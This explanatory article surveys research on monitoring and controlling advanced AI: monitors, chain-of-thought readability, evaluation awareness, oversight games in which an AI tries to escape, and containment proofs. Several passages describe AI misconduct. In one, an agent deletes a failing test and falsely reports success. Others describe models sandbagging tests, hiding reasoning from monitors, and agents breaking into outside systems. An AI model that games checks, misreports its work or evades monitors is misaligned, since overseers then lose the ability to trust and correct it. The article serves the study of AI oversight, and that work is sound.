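# Whether advanced AI can be monitored and controlled as it grows more capable, and what this means for misuse

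## What it means to monitor and control an AI system

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means finding out what an AI system is doing by testing it beforehand, watching it in use and investigating afterwards. Control is the ability to limit, stop or reverse what the system does, whatever the system or its user is trying to do. Many researchers and officials argue that both become harder as AI grows more capable, and that criminals, hostile states and other bad actors stand to gain. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by 40 experts, warns that capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. In a United Nations press release (2026), the panel's co-chair, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said that science cannot currently guarantee that growing capabilities won't lead to a catastrophe,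 whether an AI system causes it "on its own" or people with bad intentions use the system to cause it.

### Chatbots, agents and weapons

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means the same model can draft a letter, repair a computer program or explain a contract. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with narrow AI, which does a single job such as playing chess or classifying animals in photographs. Military AI can be either kind. Software that picks out vehicles in drone footage is narrow, while a staff officer who wants a summary of intelligence reports may use a general-purpose model.

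An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line, with little human direction. If a traveller asks a chatbot how to get from Leeds to Paris on Friday, it writes an itinerary and the traveller decides whether to book. Given the same request, an agent can open the rail company's website, choose the seats, enter the card details and pay. The same model may run both, but the agent's software passes the model's output to a tool, feeds the result back and repeats until the task is finished.

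This changes oversight considerably, because a person reads a chatbot's answer before anything happens, but may learn what an agent did only afterwards, for example from a receipt. Agents also work on longer tasks than they used to. The United Nations panel cites an estimate that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, has been doubling every four to seven months.

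### Knowing and stopping

A homeowner on holiday sees on her kitchen camera that water is spreading across the floor. She can monitor the leak but has no control over it, because she can't shut the water off from where she is. Her neighbour is standing next to the stopcock and could shut it off in a second, but he doesn't know that a pipe has burst, so he has control without monitoring.

A company that reads its agents' logs every morning will learn at nine o'clock that an agent deleted a database at two, too late to stop it. A company with an off switch but no alarm can stop an agent but may not know when to do so. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists interruptibility (roughly, whether people can halt an agent) and legibility (whether they can make sense of what it is doing) separately among its ten principles for managing agents. Halting an agent may also come too late,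 since an engineer can restore a deleted file from a backup but can't make a leaked password secret again.

Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Its developer can neither monitor how people use it nor intervene when they misuse it, as the United Nations panel points out, and other people can retrain it for malicious purposes. Developers of proprietary models keep the parameters private and are much better placed to monitor and intervene, though the panel still rates their ability to mitigate misuse as "maximum but currently insufficient".

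A monitor is a person or program, often another AI model, that reviews what a system or its user does and flags problems. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, reports in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) that AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use monitors when training, testing and deploying AI systems. METR also tries to measure monitorability, which is how well a monitor can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. How many problems a monitor catches depends on both the monitor's skill and how readable the system is, so a better monitor can make up for a less readable system, at least for a while.

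Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes testing before release less reliable. A model that recognises a test may behave differently, so its good behaviour there is weak evidence of how it will behave with real customers. The United Nations panel adds that a model might temporarily do worse on tests of dangerous capabilities, either because people instructed it to or of its own accord.

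### Where a monitor can look

*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists four places to look when overseeing an AI system, taken from a May 2026 report by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. An invented example shows how the four places differ. A programmer tells an agent to repair some software until it passes all its automated tests. The agent cannot find the fault, so it deletes the one test that fails and reports that the software now works.

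Internal activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes its input. People cannot read them directly, but researchers can train a second, much simpler program to recognise patterns in them. The United Nations panel describes one that predicts whether the model is being honest. In the invented case, such a program might raise an alarm as the agent writes its false report. Outsiders can use it on a proprietary model only if the developer gives them access to the model's activations.

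The chain of thought is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers or acts. The agent's might include a line such as "the quickest way to pass is to remove this test", which a monitor would almost certainly notice. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), written partly by researchers at several AI companies, describes this text as a rare chance to look for "the intent to misbehave", but acknowledges that some misbehaviour will go undetected. The method relies on the text accurately reflecting what led to the action, and researchers have to check whether it does.

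External actions are what the agent does outside the model, such as running commands, changing files and submitting forms. The programmer's log would record the deletion but not the reason for it, and programmers often delete out-of-date tests. Jordan Taylor, a co-author of the institute's report, describes monitoring actions alone as a baseline that works for tasks in which a harmful act is plainly incriminating. It is also the only kind of monitoring available to many outsiders. For example, the owner of a website can record only what a visiting agent does there.

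When several agents share a job, a monitor needs to see the messages between them. Suppose one agent tells another to "clear whatever is blocking the release", and the second deletes the test. Neither agent's record looks especially bad by itself, and the monitor needs the message to connect them. Taylor notes that current systems exchange such messages in ordinary text, so a monitor can read them.

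### Watching the system and watching the user

Bengio's remark is that harm may come from AI "on its own" or from malicious users, so both may need watching. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, separates the cases by who the adversary is. In misuse, the adversary is the user, who instructs the system to cause harm. In what the paper calls misalignment, it is the AI system, which knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. The paper adds a category of mistakes, in which the system causes harm without realising it and there is no adversary.

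An "unintended action" is something an AI system does that neither its developer nor its user wanted. The term covers both misalignment and mistakes, which can be hard to tell apart from the outside. Many are mundane. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) treats failure as a normal part of how agents work, because an agent has to turn a goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and can go wrong at either step. Agents misread what the user meant, make false assumptions, lose track of context and cut corners to get a task done.

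A method that catches unintended actions may be useless against misuse. A monitor that reads chains of thought for signs that a model is deceiving its user or ignoring instructions would probably catch the agent that deleted the test. But a fraudster might ask a model for a short, courteous email in the style of a finance director, asking the accounts department to update a supplier's bank details. The model reasons about tone and length, and the monitor finds nothing wrong because the model is following instructions and not deceiving its user. The email is harmful because the user is not the finance director, and that fact appears nowhere in the model's reasoning. To catch the fraud, the developer would have to check who holds the account, what else they have asked for, and whether other accounts are sending the same request.

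Checks on users have the opposite gap, because they miss an agent that misbehaves while working for an honest user. The programmer in the earlier case would pass any such check, and the agent would still delete the test.

This is why Shah and colleagues propose different defences for each. Against misuse, they would train models to refuse harmful requests, run programs that score requests for signs of harm, and restrict dangerous capabilities to vetted users. Against misalignment, they would treat the AI system much as a security department treats an employee it does not fully trust, limiting what the system can reach and watching what it does. They accept that the two risks can overlap, since a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it copy its own parameters out of the company.

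Safeguards are measures meant to prevent misuse, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering requests and answers, or checking who the user is. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help it is meant to refuse. A universal jailbreak works across a class of harmful requests, so an attacker can reuse it instead of finding a new one for each request.

Making an AI system obedient does not prevent misuse and may make it worse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) considers artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that matches or surpasses people at almost all intellectual tasks. It suggests that a system with less agency, meaning less of a tendency to pursue its own goals, carries less risk of misalignment but more risk of misuse. Such a system has less reason to resist a bad order. This argument concerns future systems and rests on reasoning alone. For less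 capable systems, however, the paper says that agency makes misuse more severe, because an agent can pursue a dangerous objective without further help from the person who set it.

Shah and colleagues count something as misuse only if it goes against the developer's wishes. This definition suits a company with millions of customers, but not a government that builds a weapon and turns it on civilians, because the government is both developer and user. War requires a broader definition, in which misuse is harm that a person or organisation deliberately causes with the help of an AI system. Weapons exist to cause harm, so the argument over their use is mostly about whether that harm is lawful.

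### In, on and out of the loop

Military debate has its own vocabulary for control. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which the campaign group wrote with a Harvard Law School clinic, sorts robotic weapons by what the human does:

- With a human in the loop, the weapon selects targets and uses force only when a person commands it.
- With a human on the loop, the weapon selects targets and uses force by itself while a person supervises and can override it.
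- With a human out of the loop, the weapon does both without any human input or interaction.

If the person does nothing, an in-the-loop weapon holds fire, while an on-the-loop weapon shoots. An example of an on-the-loop weapon is a ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles while a sailor watches, ready to switch it off. The sailor may have only seconds to do so.

The same terms apply to civilian agents. A human is in the loop when a coding agent asks permission before every command, and on the loop when the agent works while its user loosely watches the screen.

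American policy uses terms that do not match these exactly. According to Human Rights Watch's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013), the US Defense Department's term for an on-the-loop weapon in its directive is "human-supervised autonomous weapon system". Its broader term, "autonomous weapon system", covers both these weapons and those with nobody in the loop. An American official who speaks of autonomous weapons may therefore be including some that a person can still stop.

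These labels don't measure how good the supervision is. Human Rights Watch classes some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because the supervision is so limited. It quotes a US Army lawyer who supports such weapons but wrote that oversight would fail if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp". Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when they should question it, can turn an operator into one. An officer who glances at each target a computer suggests and approves them all is in the loop by definition, even though he has little real control.

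### Three links in one claim

The claim that capable AI escapes oversight and so empowers bad actors is really a chain of three claims:

1. As AI systems become more capable, oversight of them weakens.
2. Weaker oversight opens the way to more misuse.
3. That misuse does serious harm.

Each later section tests one or more of these links. They need separate tests because evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another. For example, if models stopped writing out their reasoning in readable text, that would support the first link, but it wouldn't help the fraudster with his polite email, because the readable text was never an obstacle to him.

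The second link, from failing oversight to misuse, is the easiest to take for granted. Misuse can also rise because more people use AI or because the models have become more useful to everyone, including criminals. The United Nations panel warns that advanced technical abilities may let novices use AI maliciously, which would increase misuse even if oversight had not weakened. A count of AI-assisted crimes therefore does not show that failing oversight caused them. That would take evidence that a safeguard or monitor should have stopped the misuse but did not, or that nobody was in a position to check for it.

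As for the third link, a criminal who uses a chatbot may achieve nothing he couldn't have achieved with a search engine. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much better people do at a harmful task with an AI model than with the tools they already had. An uplift study, as Bengio and colleagues define it, compares people who have the model with a baseline, such as people who have only the internet. Uplift does not necessarily lead to harm, because someone who does better at planning an attack in a trial would still have to obtain materials, avoid the police and carry out the attack.

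## The theoretical case that control gets harder, and the replies

The argument that oversight weakens as AI systems become more capable rests on five premises:

1. Agents take more actions than people can review.
2. Agents do work that their reviewers cannot judge.
3. Models can reason without writing the reasoning down.
4. Models recognise tests and may behave differently in them.
5. Each failure does more damage.

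A reader can accept some of these premises and reject others, and each has its own reply. Premises 1 to 4 concern how much gets past oversight. Premise 5 concerns how much harm results when something does, which determines how good oversight needs to be.

### A formula for harm

A simple formula connects the premises:

H = N × m × d

The total harm over some period is H = N × m × d, where N is the number of harmful attempts, m is the share of them that oversight misses, and d is the average damage per miss. Suppose criminals try 1,000 times in a year to use an AI service for fraud. The company misses 20% of the attempts, and each miss costs a victim £5,000. The harm is 1,000 × 0.2 × £5,000, or £1 million.

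Now suppose the company releases a more capable model. Twice as many criminals find it worth abusing, and each successful fraud brings in twice as much. If the company still misses 20% of attempts, the harm is 2,000 × 0.2 × £10,000, or £4 million. To keep it at £1 million, the company must cut m from 20% to 5%. If N and d both double again, m must fall to 1.25%. If the company only halves m each time, the harm still doubles with each release, even though its monitoring is much better than before.

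Oversight can therefore improve while harm rises. But the formula doesn't show that N or d doubles when models improve, and only evidence can settle that. It also treats the three quantities as separate when they affect one another. Criminals who rarely succeed may give up, so a lower m can reduce N, while a jailbreak that spreads online can raise both. An average is also a poor guide to rare disasters, because a thousand small frauds and one attack on a power station can add up to the same H.

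### More actions than people can review

A colleague can usually read all the software a person writes, but AI agents may write far more than anyone has time to read. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) raises this objection to a Google DeepMind safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. According to the paper, review capacity is unlikely to grow with the volume of AI output, and people look less closely as they come to trust a system.

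Oversight can weaken without anyone deciding to weaken it. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* describes research on how safety margins shrink through everyday decisions that each seem sensible. For example, review requirements stay the same while the number of proposed code changes rises, and staff cut monitoring rules that have never caught a real problem.

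One reply is to have AI review the decisions. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a legal paper about government decisions, points out that an AI auditor could in theory examine every case instead of a sample, and could compare decisions to find inconsistencies. Often the alternative is no review at all, though people might prefer a human auditor. The paper accepts that AI auditors may introduce their own errors and biases.

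Those errors come in two kinds. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI monitors, defines the miss rate as the share of misbehaviour that a monitor fails to flag, and the false alarm rate as the share of harmless behaviour that it flags. When misbehaviour is rare, even a very low false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags.

Imagine that a company's monitor reads one million sessions, of which ten are malicious. It catches 90% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones:

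| | Total | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Malicious sessions | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Harmless sessions | 999,990 | about 1,000 | about 998,990 |

Only nine of about 1,009 alarms are real, fewer than one in a hundred. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each alarm, reviewing them all takes about 168 hours, or more than four working weeks. After a few hundred false alarms, the reviewer may well start dismissing alarms at a glance, including some of the nine real ones.

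Overlooking this effect is the base-rate fallacy, and tests of monitors can hide the problem because they contain far more misuse than real traffic does. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict unethical actions, corrects for this by assuming that 8% of cases are malicious. At that rate the imaginary monitor would look very good, because nearly 99% of its alarms would be real. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compares monitors by how many harmful runs they catch while flagging fewer than 10% of harmless ones. This is a reasonable comparison, but a monitor close to that limit would raise almost 100,000 false alarms in the example.

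Catching the tenth malicious session would barely change the reviewer's workload. A second, more careful monitor that reads only the flagged sessions would help much more. If it forwards 90% of the malicious ones and 1% of the harmless ones, the reviewer gets about eight real alarms and ten false ones. But the two monitors together miss 19% of malicious sessions instead of 10%, which nearly doubles m. The calculation assumes that the second monitor doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

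In practice, the flood of false alarms is avoidable in at least some settings. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many from staff deliberately testing the system, and no real conversation triggered the highest level. That is at most about one alert per 10,000 runs, few enough for a large company to review easily.

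It is harder to know how much the monitor missed. It flagged everything that employees had separately reported, but employees probably notice mostly the obvious cases. The figures also cover only a company's own staff and coding agents, so they are weak evidence about monitoring a public service, where some users are fraudsters.

### Work that reviewers cannot judge

*The Oversight Game* (2025) describes the scalable oversight problem as that of supervising systems whose abilities may exceed people's ability to assess whether their work is correct. For example, a charity's treasurer might ask an agent whether a new shop will change the charity's tax position, and get back ten well-organised pages full of references to tax law. The treasurer could read all of it and still be unable to tell whether the answer is right.

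One reply is that checking work is often easier than doing it. Filling in a hard sudoku may take an hour, but anyone can check the finished grid in a minute or two. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof line by line, even if no person could have found it. People can also divide work into steps and check each one. *The Oversight Game* cites research in which feedback on each step of a mathematical argument trained models significantly better than feedback on the final answer alone.

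Other work is harder to check. A reviewer who wants to be sure a program contains no hidden weakness has to consider every way of attacking it, while an attacker needs only one that works. The treasurer also has no correct answer to compare against without paying an accountant to do the work again.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended tasks. They report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers produced by frontier agents. This is mildly reassuring for oversight, since AI seems to be advancing fastest where people can most easily check its work, and experts could still recognise poor work in at least one open-ended field. This may change if agents improve at open-ended work too.

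### How far a weaker overseer can reach

When people cannot judge a system's work, they might use a weaker AI model that they trust to check a stronger one that they don't. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, try to estimate how often this would succeed. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch bad behaviour, and a Houdini, which tries to get away with it. Each player has an Elo rating, the kind of score that chess players use. The Guard's chance of winning is

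p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G) / 400))

where E_H is the Houdini's rating at the game and E_G is the Guard's. Evenly matched players each have a 50% chance. A Guard that is 200 points behind wins about 24% of the time, and one that is 400 points behind wins about 9%.

A model's skill at a particular game differs from its general ability, which Engels and colleagues measure with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They assume that skill at a game changes in three stages as general ability rises. Below some minimum ability, a model cannot play at all, so small gains in general ability make no difference. Above that minimum, skill rises steadily with general ability until the model plays as well as anyone can and stops improving, which happens quickly in noughts and crosses.

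The team had models play four games against one another, fitted lines to the results and used them to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the Houdini were 400 points ahead in general ability:

| Game | The Guard's task | Side that gains more from general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Guard | 51.7% |
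| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden flaw in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | Guard | 9.4% |

The Debate figure is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. The estimates for all four games also assume the most favourable number of steps in what Engels and colleagues call nested oversight, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker for the next. Every step has to succeed, so three steps with a 90% chance each have only a 73% chance overall.

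The results also support the reply that monitors improve too. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, Guards gained more from general ability than Houdinis did. If both sides became more capable and the gap between them stayed the same, oversight in those games would improve. Even in Backdoor Code, stronger models wrote more flaws that worked, but not flaws that were harder to spot. The size of the gap therefore matters more than how capable the stronger system is, and a company can keep the gap small by using its best trusted model as the monitor. However, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* warns of a circular dependence if AI systems help to write the monitors and logging tools that later oversee AI.

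None of the four percentages is the chance of keeping control of a real system. The researchers instructed the models to act maliciously, and they acknowledge that many of the coding flaws were obvious to humans. The 10.0% estimate for Backdoor Code is also surprising given their finding that even the strongest Houdinis barely exceeded a 50% success rate against the weakest Guards. The figures depend heavily on fitted lines, and real oversight may follow different ones.

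Engels and colleagues also show how small risks accumulate. If each round of oversight has a 10% chance of failing, the chance of getting through seven rounds without a failure is slightly below half. With a 1% risk per round, the chance drops below half after 69 rounds. This calculation assumes that the rounds are independent and that a single failure is permanent. A failure would be permanent if an AI system escaped human control for good, but most coding errors are not permanent.

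### Whether perfect control is impossible

A more sweeping argument holds that no overseer could do the job, however capable it was. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply a classic result in computer science to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than the most gifted people. Their proof goes as follows:

1. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. This is the halting problem.
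2. Suppose that someone has nevertheless written a perfect harm checker. It takes any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly answers whether running that program would harm people.
3. Choose any program, T, and any input for it. Write a new program that first runs T on that input, cut off from the outside world, and afterwards runs a routine that harms people.
4. The new program harms people only if T stops, because otherwise it never reaches the harmful routine.
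5. Give the new program to the harm checker. If it answers "harmful", T stops. If it answers "harmless", T runs forever.
6. The checker has now solved the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. A perfect harm checker therefore cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend this to superintelligence by assuming that such a system could simulate any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. Controlling it would then require a checker that works for every program.

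The Max Planck Society's public summary of the research, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, has a much stronger title than the theorem supports. The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but people may still be able to check a particular program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, compares this with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. CSER adds that engineers could design an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

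An agent that answers customers' questions about their orders might have to send every request through a small filter that only allows it to look up an order number. An engineer can check the filter thoroughly without predicting what the model will write, and can then be confident that the agent will not delete the database through that route. The agent might still give a customer bad advice, so the check covers only one kind of harm.

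The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues also uses a very demanding definition of control, which requires a method to block every harmful run and allow every harmless one. The theorem does not rule out a cautious gatekeeper that blocks whatever it cannot prove safe, because such a gatekeeper doesn't have to allow every harmless run. But it would block many harmless runs, and might make the AI system much less useful.

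Alfonseca and colleagues accept some of this. They say engineers already prove that restricted kinds of program are correct, for example in train scheduling, and that approximate methods could bring the error rate arbitrarily close to zero without reaching it. They doubt that such restrictions would suit a superintelligence working on epidemics or climate change, because it would need information about the whole world. CSER concedes that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice even where no theorem rules out predicting them.

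The theorem doesn't help much in judging whether control gets harder, because it applies to ordinary software as much as to advanced AI. Alfonseca and colleagues note that people run billions of programs every day without a formal guarantee of safety.

### Reasoning that need not be written down

A chain of thought is useful to a monitor only if the model needs to write one. The more a model can work out before it writes its first word, the less its text has to contain. Some researchers are also exploring latent reasoning, in which a model reasons in its internal numbers and produces no readable text until it answers. UK AISI says that if this replaced text-based reasoning, one of the strongest sources of oversight would disappear.

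Many AI safety researchers expect alignment, meaning getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, to become harder even with models that still write their reasoning out, as agents learn to reason covertly. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe this view as common after the summer 2026 incidents, in which AI agents under test broke into outside computer systems. They themselves look for a middle ground between these researchers and cybersecurity specialists.

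The reply is that this loss depends partly on developers' choices. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, in *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), urge developers to keep reasoning and memory in text where possible, and recommend leaving the most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training. If a company penalised a model every time its chain of thought mentioned cheating, the model might learn to cheat without mentioning it, which would make the chain of thought less reliable as evidence.

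Whether companies will make that choice is uncertain. A company that rejected a faster or cheaper design to keep its models readable could lose customers to a rival that adopted it. Monitors could fall back on internal activations, and Taylor and colleagues report that developers have begun to use simple programs that read these activations in some products. They consider the more advanced methods too immature for most safety-critical work. Monitors could also still track an agent's actions, since deleting a file leaves the same trace however the agent reasoned.

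### Tests that models recognise

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may well grow with capability, because more capable models are likely to be better at spotting clues such as a company with an implausible name or a password left conveniently in view. This awareness makes good behaviour in a test weak evidence of how a model will behave outside it. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI systems, warns that evaluation awareness can combine with other behaviours, such as deception, to produce especially bad outcomes.

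Testers can respond by making tests more like real work, for example by basing them on genuine requests. A model that could not tell tests from real work could not choose to behave well only in tests. But testers cannot give an agent control of a working power station to see whether it causes a blackout, and a simulated station may contain clues that it is a test. Companies can also monitor models in real use, where this problem is less acute, but harmful actions there have real consequences.

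### What experts expect

Taylor and colleagues offer the most systematic assessment of these pressures. They interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, governments, non-profit organisations and universities, reviewed the literature, and identified more than twenty ways oversight could degrade. Their main finding is that the conditions current oversight depends on are likely to erode unless people intervene, and that newer methods are not yet mature enough to replace current ones.

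They also find that current methods largely work well on today's systems. Taylor, speaking only for himself, calls the present state of oversight "not great, not terrible". He says that when AI systems deliberately do bad things, people can usually catch them by reading their reasoning or because the systems admit it. Researchers can also usually find a model's hidden goal if the model is aware of it. He suspects that overseers may be "playing on easy-mode" compared with what is to come.

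Even if each possible failure is unlikely, the chance of at least one grows with their number. If there were twenty independent ways for oversight to degrade, each with a 5% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 64%. The real ones are not independent, some would do much more damage than others, and losing one source of evidence might leave the rest intact. But UK AISI notes that many of the properties oversight depends on are not routinely measured, so some of the loss could go unnoticed.

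The experts disagreed about several questions that would change the outlook, including whether latent reasoning will become dominant and whether monitoring and controlling actions will be enough to prevent harm. Besides watching an agent's actions, a company can block a suspicious one, reverse it or make the model try again. If these measures are enough, companies can rely on them without being sure that the model itself is trustworthy. Otherwise, companies need much better evidence about the model before releasing it.

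The experts had a similar dispute over honeypots, staged situations that give a model an opportunity to misbehave. If a model doesn't take the opportunity, it might be well behaved, or it might only have detected the test. The experts also disagreed about whether training a model to be honest and open about its reasoning would work outside the training environment.

These ratings are informed judgements rather than measurements. Taylor and colleagues define a "likely" pathway as one with a 55–75% chance of reaching a given severity before AI fully automates AI research and development. Their ratings do not cover systems that far exceed human abilities. Engels and colleagues' games are more relevant to such systems, but they are a much cruder guide.

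### More damage from each failure

More capable systems can do more harm when oversight fails, both because of their abilities and because people give them more access. For example, an agent that only drafts emails can embarrass its user, but it could empty the user's bank account if given the bank details. Gabe and Shimi (2026) argue more broadly in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology* that destroying is much easier than building, so people find a new technology's destructive uses before its constructive ones. They also believe that society has lost its ability to consistently absorb such shocks. The argument is sweeping, and some of their examples, such as social media and junk food, may not be much of a guide to AI.

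The most direct reply is to limit what an agent is allowed to do. If it can prepare a payment but needs its user's approval to send more than £200, a single mistaken payment made without approval can lose at most £200. In the formula, this caps d even if the monitor misses everything. Data & Society include setting an agent's task and permissions beforehand in what they call steering, and recommend combining it with live monitoring and later audits because each has limits. A tightly restricted agent is less useful, so users have a reason to loosen the restrictions, and Help Net Security describes how permission exceptions accumulate. These limits also don't stop a criminal who runs an open-weight model on his own computer, since he sets the permissions himself.

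Society can also prepare for failures it does not prevent. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They want it to become central and see alignment as only one of many defences. Because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they want defences that go beyond keeping those models from people who would misuse them.

If an accounts department always phones a supplier on a number it already has on file before changing the supplier's bank details, it will prevent most fraud by emails requesting such changes. This works whether a person or an AI model wrote the email, and whether or not any monitor noticed it. A hospital that can work on paper for a week will lose less from a cyberattack than one that must close. Both measures reduce d, even when the attacker uses an open-weight model.

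Resilience takes time to build, however. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the pace at which AI transforms society will depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in AI capabilities. If that change is slow, it could also delay the defences they recommend, while a small criminal gang can start using a new model the day it comes out. Defences may already be falling further behind in critical infrastructure, such as power and water. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functions of American infrastructure, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks.

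## Experiments on whether AI systems can still be read and tested

Two of the five premises are fairly easy to test in a laboratory: that models can reason without writing the reasoning down, and that they recognise tests. UK AISI predicted in May 2026 that the foundations of oversight were likely to erode, and then tracked them in its tests of frontier models before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026) that many of the properties that make agents monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. Other research supports this finding. But most of the measurements are recent, cover only a few models and show what models do when told to, which may differ from what they do unprompted.

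### Why models write their reasoning out

A language model produces text in tokens, each a short word or part of a longer one. For every token, the input passes through a fixed number of layers of calculation, which limits how many steps the model can carry out one after another before producing that token. Writing down an intermediate result makes problems that need more steps manageable, because the result becomes part of the input for the next token. Similarly, most adults can work out 7 × 8 in their heads but need paper for 4,738 × 2,916, and anyone who reads the paper afterwards can see how they got the answer.

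The chain of thought is therefore most useful to a monitor when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing out its reasoning. On an easy task, the model can leave out its reasoning or write something that has little to do with how it reached the answer. It will probably fail a hard task unless it writes out at least part of its reasoning. For example, an agent needs almost no planning to delete one inconvenient test. It needs much more to hide a flaw in a large program so that the program still works and neither the tests nor a reviewer catch the flaw, and some of that planning would probably appear in the text.

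Tomek Korbak and his co-authors argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers should invest in reading this text alongside their existing safety methods. They warned that the signal might be fragile and recommended that developers consider how each design and training decision would affect it.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, from late 2025, describes three types of test for how well a monitor can understand a model's behavior from its chain of thought. An intervention test changes something in the task, for example by adding a hint to the question, and checks whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. A process test checks whether the monitor can tell which of several methods the model used. An outcome-property test checks whether the monitor can tell that the finished work has a certain property, such as a deliberate flaw.

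Monitors that saw only actions and final outputs did far worse than monitors that read the chain of thought. Longer chains of thought were also generally easier to monitor. The paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, also examined reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts at a task. This training did not materially reduce monitorability in the frontier models of the time, even though it rewards results whether or not anyone can follow the reasoning.

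According to the paper, developers can replace a large model that thinks briefly with a smaller one that thinks for longer and does the task equally well. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power overall. The results were also fairly encouraging for overseeing a strong model with a weaker one. A weak monitor caught more when it had longer to think, and the extra time helped it more if it could read the strong model's chain of thought.

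### How much a model can do without writing

All of this depends on models needing to write. To find out how much they can do without it, researchers give a model maths problems and make it answer immediately. Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, expressed the result as a time horizon, borrowing a method that METR developed for longer tasks. Each problem has an estimated time, t, that a typical entrant in a mathematics competition would need to solve it. A curve fitted to the model's results then gives its chance of success:

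P = 1 / (1 + (t / T)^k)

T is the time horizon, the problem length at which the model succeeds half the time, and k determines how quickly the success rate falls as problems get longer. If T is 40 minutes and k is 1, the model solves 80% of ten-minute problems and 20% of 160-minute problems. A model will therefore solve some problems well beyond its horizon and fail at some shorter ones.

In tests described in UK AISI's December report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed no written working to solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news article on the findings (Ifeng 凤凰网, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, 2026). No model the institute had tested before got past problems of about six minutes.

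*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reached a similar conclusion with a broader set of tasks that included puzzles and causal reasoning. It roughly estimates Astra's time horizon at between eight minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide partly because Astra solved nearly every problem, leaving few hard enough to show its limit. Before Astra's release in September 2026, the same team had used data from 2019 to April 2026 to forecast that such horizons could exceed seven minutes by 2028 and would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

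The 40-minute and six-minute figures are estimates of difficulty, not measured times. Greenblatt asked another AI model how long each problem would take a person, and thought the answers roughly reasonable. The errors could be large, but only very large ones could account for a sixfold jump, and a second team using different tasks also found Astra well ahead of expectations. It is less clear that the jump is part of a trend, since it rests on one model. Solving a 40-minute maths problem also does not necessarily mean a model could manage 40 minutes' worth of scheming, because a competition problem states everything the solver needs to know, whereas an agent that wants to deceive its overseers has to find out what they can see and adjust as it goes.

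There is some reason to expect other models to follow. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, links unwritten reasoning to perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ)

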